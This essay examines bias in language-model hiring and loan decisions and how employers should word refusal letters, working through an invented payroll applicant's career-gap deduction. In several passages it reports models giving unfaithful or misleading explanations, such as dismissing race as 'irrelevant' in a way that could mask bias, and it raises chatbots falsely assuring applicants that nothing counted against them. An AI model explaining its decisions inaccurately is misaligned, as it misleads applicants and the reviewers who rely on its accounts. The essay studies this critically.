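One of the seven models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, discussed demographics much more openly than the others. In one comparison, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes argued in university admissions that an applicant would add diversity, but in loan decisions it tended to describe the applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

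That last phrase is in effect a non-discrimination disclaimer. Arcuschin and colleagues count an attribute as mentioned even when the model dismisses it, which is a weakness in their method. A model that favoured one race while routinely declaring race irrelevant would not appear in their results, even though its explanation would be more misleading than not mentioning race at all.

Objectionable reasons do sometimes appear in a model's explanation. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), language models chose between candidates with the same qualifications and tended to pick those without a disability. The explanations often included the assumption that a disabled person would need accommodations or couldn't adapt to the workplace. Like the coffee shop's answer to Dimitri, such an explanation would be hurtful to read, but the candidate would at least have evidence.

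### Explanations can still be informative

These results don't mean that a model's account of its own decisions is worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help predict what a model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models answered questions about things like a patient's heart disease or a person's income, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

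gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong.

In the income task, changing someone's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, but changing a protected attribute (sex, race or age) did not make one more likely.

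This is compatible with the hiring and loan experiments. If race changes only 6 decisions in 100, an explanation that omits it can still predict most of the other 94, but not those 6. The income task also required the models to estimate a fact about someone, not to decide whether that person deserved a loan.

### Instructions, names and newer models

Telling a model to ignore gender doesn't reliably remove gender bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 Japanese-style résumés with male and female names. The models favoured women, and an instruction to be neutral barely changed this preference, while removing the name eliminated nearly all of it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking for a rationale reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

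Removing names from résumés still leaves proxies for race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models they tested favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

They had more success with changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for Black and white applicants, and for men and women, to find the direction in which each pair of groups differs. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint:

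v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of numbers, u is the direction, v · u is the applicant's position along u, and b is the midpoint. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in all four adjusted models, and usually below 1. The method also reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from them. An employer can use the method only with access to the model's internals, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to customers.

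The problem may be smaller in newer models. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs against a fixed list of seven criteria. They then added a name or a statement of the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin. Neither model's average scores or rankings changed significantly. The fixed criteria may have helped, and the study did not examine the models' reasons.

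The scores also varied when the CV stayed the same. Across seven identical runs, an average of 18% of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's usual shortlists missed the top five, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Luna. Variation of this size can hide a small bias, so an auditor who changes the gender on a CV and scores it only once can't tell whether gender changed the score.

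## Four rules for what to say, tested on one job refusal

People who design refusal letters usually want a rule they can apply to every letter. There are four obvious options, and the example below shows how they differ. Its applicant, company and scores are invented.

### Hannah's career gap

Hannah applies to a company in Melbourne for a job as a payroll officer. She once stopped working for three years to look after her son, who was seriously ill. The application form asks about gaps, so she explains this in a sentence. The company's software reads her employment dates, but not her explanation, and gives her a score:

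| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Experience | 38 |
| Qualifications | 20 |
| Skills test (maximum 30) | 22 |
| Three years out of work | −15 |
| Total | 65 |

Applicants need 70 points for an interview. They also need a current certificate in the company's payroll software, and Hannah's certificate expired while she was at home. Failing to meet either requirement is enough for a refusal.

A career gap is not a protected attribute under the Fair Work Act, but sex and family or carer's responsibilities are, and a gap can be a proxy for both. Some of the people Sheard interviewed said an unbroken work history could be a proxy for sex, age or disability. The example is also realistic because 62% of Australian organisations made moderate or extensive use of AI in recruitment in 2024, according to an industry index cited by Sheard (2025) in *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem*.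 Hannah may also find the gap painful to discuss because it reminds her of her son's illness.

### Rule 1: never name protected or sensitive features

Under this rule, the company can mention the certificate but not the gap:

> Thank you for applying to be our payroll officer. We are not inviting you to an interview because you don't have a current certificate in our payroll software.

The best argument for the rule is that giving reasons can do harm. *Applicant reactions to rejection* (2011) reports that feedback on performance lowered the well-being of rejected applicants in one of its two studies. Reasons can also discourage people from trying again. *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with candidates rejected by a staffing company. Women were less likely than men to apply for later jobs, but the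 gap nearly disappeared when the company gave no reason or said that the problem was "fit" rather than "quality".

Those results support tact, but they don't show that the women were better off. Hannah will lose 15 points every time she applies to this company. "Fit" can also hide a deduction like hers, because some recruiters told Sheard they had chosen "a good fit" as what their software should look for.

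Hannah's letter is true and unlikely to hurt her much. But she may spend $600 and several weekends renewing the certificate, apply again and get another 65. She also has no reason to suspect discrimination, so she can't contest it. Martens and colleagues note that explanations can support unfair decisions, for example when those that reveal an illegal feature are automatically removed. A company that followed this rule out of kindness would do much the same.

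### Rule 2: name every feature that mattered

This rule produces a much fuller letter:

> We are not inviting you to an interview. You don't have a current certificate in our payroll software, and you scored 65 when the pass mark was 70. You received 38 points for experience, 20 for qualifications and 22 out of 30 for the skills test. We deducted 15 points for your three years out of work.

Hannah can now see that she would have had 80 points without the deduction. She can ask a lawyer whether the deduction is indirect discrimination. She can also see that renewing the certificate won't be enough. But she has to read that she lost 15 points for the years she spent looking after her son.

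The main argument for the rule is that people who know only some of the reasons will fix the wrong things. Arunkumar V, whose study included the family that applied for public housing, examined language models' explanations of refusals that had several reasons. Many of the explanations gave at least one reason completely and correctly, but in 37% of these cases, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation cited.

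Arunkumar V also had six language models play the person who receives the explanation and choose what to change. When the explanation named one of several reasons, 73% of their answers changed only facts connected with that reason. Depending on the model, the answers dealt with every reason in 1% to 4% of these trials, compared with 11% to 96% when the explanation named all the reasons. Real applicants may behave differently from language models, but they too can hardly fix a problem they haven't been told about.

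A company that uses a language model to write its letters can improve them by asking for every reason. The table gives the share of explanations that cited enough for some change to reverse the refusal:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for every reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 99% |

Asking three of the smaller models to say exactly what the person should change did not help. Calculating all the reasons first and putting them in the prompt worked much better, raising the same three models to an average of 95%.

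The company should check that a letter is true and also ask what would happen if Hannah did everything it suggests. The letter under rule 1 would fail the second test. When GPT-6 Luna rated whether an explanation's reasons were correct, it rated an explanation that could work above one that couldn't only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it rated whether changing the facts named would reverse the decision, the figure was 97%.

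Even an explanation that passes may be of little use to Hannah, because she can't change her past. Arunkumar V's stricter measure accounts for this by treating some facts as fixed. If the gap counts as fixed, Hannah has to renew the certificate and gain 5 more points, for instance by scoring 27 in the skills test. The full letter gives her enough information to work this out.

The rule is harder to follow when a model has hundreds of inputs. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected borrower who receives a list of the top 100 features, when $200 more income would have been enough to get the loan. A long list may also hurt more than its individual items would, because features can become more sensitive in combination, as Singh and colleagues note.

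Arunkumar V's own recommendation is less demanding than rule 2. When an agency refuses someone a benefit, it should either give all the reasons or tell the person that there are several. Hannah was refused for two reasons in this sense, the certificate and the low score. A letter can give both without listing every feature that affected the score.

### Rule 3: fit the content to the person and setting

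A manager who follows this rule might write:

> We are not inviting you to an interview, for two reasons. You need a current certificate in our payroll software, and your score was 5 points below the pass mark. Our scoring software takes points off for time out of work. You would have reached the pass mark without this deduction, so please tell us if you would like a person to review your score. You don't need to say why you were out of work.

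Hannah learns the two reasons and what she might object to. The letter is probably less hurtful than the full list because it doesn't put a number on her three years at home. It also uses the phrase "time out of work", which is more accurate than "childcare" because the software had no information about why she had stopped working.

The argument for the rule is that readers need different things. Data protection experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) said that explanations depend on the audience and on context such as the sector, the country and the law. An applicant, a hiring manager and a court would each need a different account of Hannah's score.

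The rule is weak because it leaves so much to the writer. Another manager might sincerely believe that Hannah has been through enough, leave out the gap and send the letter from rule 1. To prevent this, the company needs a clearer idea of what "fit" means.

### What contextual integrity adds

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that people should share personal information according to the norms of the setting in which they received it. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. Patients lose no privacy by telling their doctors about their illnesses, for example, as long as the doctors don't tell the patients' employers.

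Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the conditions on passing it on. She calls these conditions transmission principles. Applied to Hannah, they look like this:

| | Hannah explains her gap | The company sends its letter |
|---|---|---|
| About whom | Hannah and her son | Hannah |
| Sender | Hannah | The company |
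| Recipient | The people handling her application | Hannah and anyone else who sees it |
| Type | Family and health information | Reasons for a refusal |
| Condition | In confidence, to help them assess her | Only Hannah should receive it, unless she agrees or the law requires otherwise |

The table shows that calling a topic "sensitive" helps very little in deciding whether to mention it. The company could mention the gap in an email to Hannah, but should not leave the same message on a shared answering machine or send it to her referee. It should be even more careful with her son's illness, since he did not apply for the job.

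The theory also helps with information that the company has inferred. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum discusses how the American store Target used customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. She argues that the norms for shopping records don't automatically extend to a pregnancy inferred from them. Similarly, if Hannah had given only her employment dates, the company should not write about her "years at home with a child". Even if the guess was right, she could reasonably ask who had made it and why.

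Norms can be bad, so Nissenbaum includes a way to judge them. She starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then considers the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. If applicants learned that the company shared explanations of career gaps, they would probably stop giving them.

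The presumption in favour of established norms is awkward here, because many employers customarily give rejected applicants little or no explanation. Nissenbaum acknowledges that practices may become established because they suit the powerful, and hopes that careful analysis will expose this. But Diamantis (2025) argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory is so open to interpretation that courts applying it would tend to favour companies, which have more money and more litigation experience. Hannah's employer has a similar advantage when it decides what is appropriate to tell her.

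A theory of privacy is also of limited use for judging a letter to the person it describes. Hannah already knows about her gap, so an email that only she reads is hardly a breach of her privacy, however much it hurts. The theory's five parts also leave out what the recipient does with the information, although by 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly inclined to add this. Hannah expected the company to read her employment dates, but she objects that it took off 15 points because of them.

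### Rule 4: give a short reason and let the person ask for more

The fourth rule gives Hannah more control:

> We are not inviting you to an interview because your certificate in our payroll software has expired and your score was below our pass mark. You can reply to this email to ask how we calculated your score or to have us review it.

If Hannah replies, the company sends her the full list of points. The argument for this rule is that she can decide how much to read. Singh and colleagues made the same argument for loans. The company also doesn't have to guess how she feels about the gap.

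This works only if the short reason shows her that there is something to ask about. If it mentioned only the certificate, she would have little reason to reply. Even if it gave both reasons, she might not reply for fear of seeming difficult. A private link to the details would help, since she could open it without contacting anyone.

*Let's Get You Hired* (2025) tested a conversational system in which several AI agents explain hiring decisions and answer questions about them. Participants rated it significantly fairer than their past experiences of conventional hiring. One participant asked whether a woman's chances would change if she had taken a two-year break after childbirth. The study reports that the lack of biased answers to such questions increased participants' trust.

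That is encouraging about conversations, but it doesn't show that the hiring decisions were fair. If a chatbot told Hannah that career breaks made no difference, she might well trust the company more, and she would be wrong to do so. Such an answer is a kind of non-discrimination disclaimer, so the company should check that it is true before the chatbot gives it.

### A procedure that starts with the decision

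All four rules come too late for Hannah's main problem, which is the deduction itself. A company should therefore ask some questions before it chooses any words:

| Step | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the feature influence the decision? | Evidence from testing the system |
| 2. Was that lawful? If not, correct the decision before wording anything. | Law and evidence, often with judgement about what is reasonable |
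| 3. Does a duty to disclose apply? | Law |
| 4. What does this person need in order to act or object? | Calculation for acting, mostly judgement for objecting |
| 5. Which wording, level of detail and channel fit? | Mostly judgement, with a little evidence from experiments |
| 6. What fuller record must a reviewer get? | Law where it sets requirements, otherwise judgement |

**Step 1.** Removing Hannah's gap doesn't change the result, because she still lacks a current certificate. So the company also has to compare her scores, as with Rosa's loan application. Hannah scores 65 with the gap and 80 without it. The company can also repeat the test as if her certificate were current, in which case removing the gap gets her an interview.

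**Step 2.** The company needs figures for other applicants. Suppose 100 women and 100 men applied, and the deduction alone put 12 women and 3 men below the pass mark. The rule clearly disadvantages women, so the company needs a good reason for it.

It will have trouble finding one. According to *BiasLab* (2026), no known published study had established whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others once hired. All ten language models tested in the paper leaned towards the view that they do. The company shouldn't treat the models' agreement as evidence for Hannah, but it has no evidence against her either. A lawyer might say only that the deduction is risky and leave the company to decide what to do.

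Suppose the company drops the deduction and rescores everyone. Hannah now has 80 points. The company should also reconsider the certificate, because people who have been at home with children are more likely to have let theirs expire. This requirement is easier to defend, since a payroll officer uses the software every day. The company could still let new employees renew the certificate in their first month. Suppose it decides against this because the new officer has to run the payroll alone from the first week. Hannah is then refused only because her certificate has expired.

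**Step 3.** In Australia, the company has no general duty to give Hannah its reasons. If software alone had refused her in the European Union, she would have the right to get an explanation, have a human intervene, express her view and contest the result, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The Australian company is free to offer her the same.

**Step 4.** To act, Hannah needs to know about the certificate and whether anything else blocked her application. The company can check for other obstacles by rerunning it with a current certificate. To object, she needs to know that software calculated her score and whom to contact.

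Applicants evidently care whether an employer uses AI in hiring, which is a reason to tell them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Some employers may prefer not to mention the software for that reason.

**Step 5.** The company could now send this by email to Hannah alone:

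> Your certificate in our payroll software has expired, so we are not inviting you to an interview. You met all our other requirements. If you renew the certificate, we would be glad to hear from you about future vacancies. We use software to score applications. You can reply to this email to see your score or ask for a person to review it.

The letter doesn't mention the gap because it no longer counts. This differs from the silence in rule 1, because Hannah can renew the certificate without losing 15 points again. It is less clear whether the company should tell her about the old deduction. It didn't affect the final result, but if she has applied before, she may want to know about it. The company should tell anyone it refused earlier because of the deduction, and reconsider their application.

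If the company had found good evidence for the deduction and had lawfully kept the deduction, the letter should give both reasons, as in rule 3. It could then add that 5 more points in the skills test would make up the difference. Giving that advice before step 2 would have been premature, because the company would have been telling Hannah to work harder to offset a deduction it might not have been entitled to make.

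**Step 6.** A reviewer needs much more information than Hannah does. The record should contain the inputs and points for every applicant, the tests with and without the gap, the figures for women and men, the company's reasons for each requirement, and the letters it sent. The reviewer may need to know that Hannah was caring for a child, which helps show what the gap was a proxy for, but probably doesn't need to know that her son was ill.

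The company should keep both Hannah's original score of 65 and her corrected score of 80. If it saved only the 80, someone reading the record might think the software had never marked her down.
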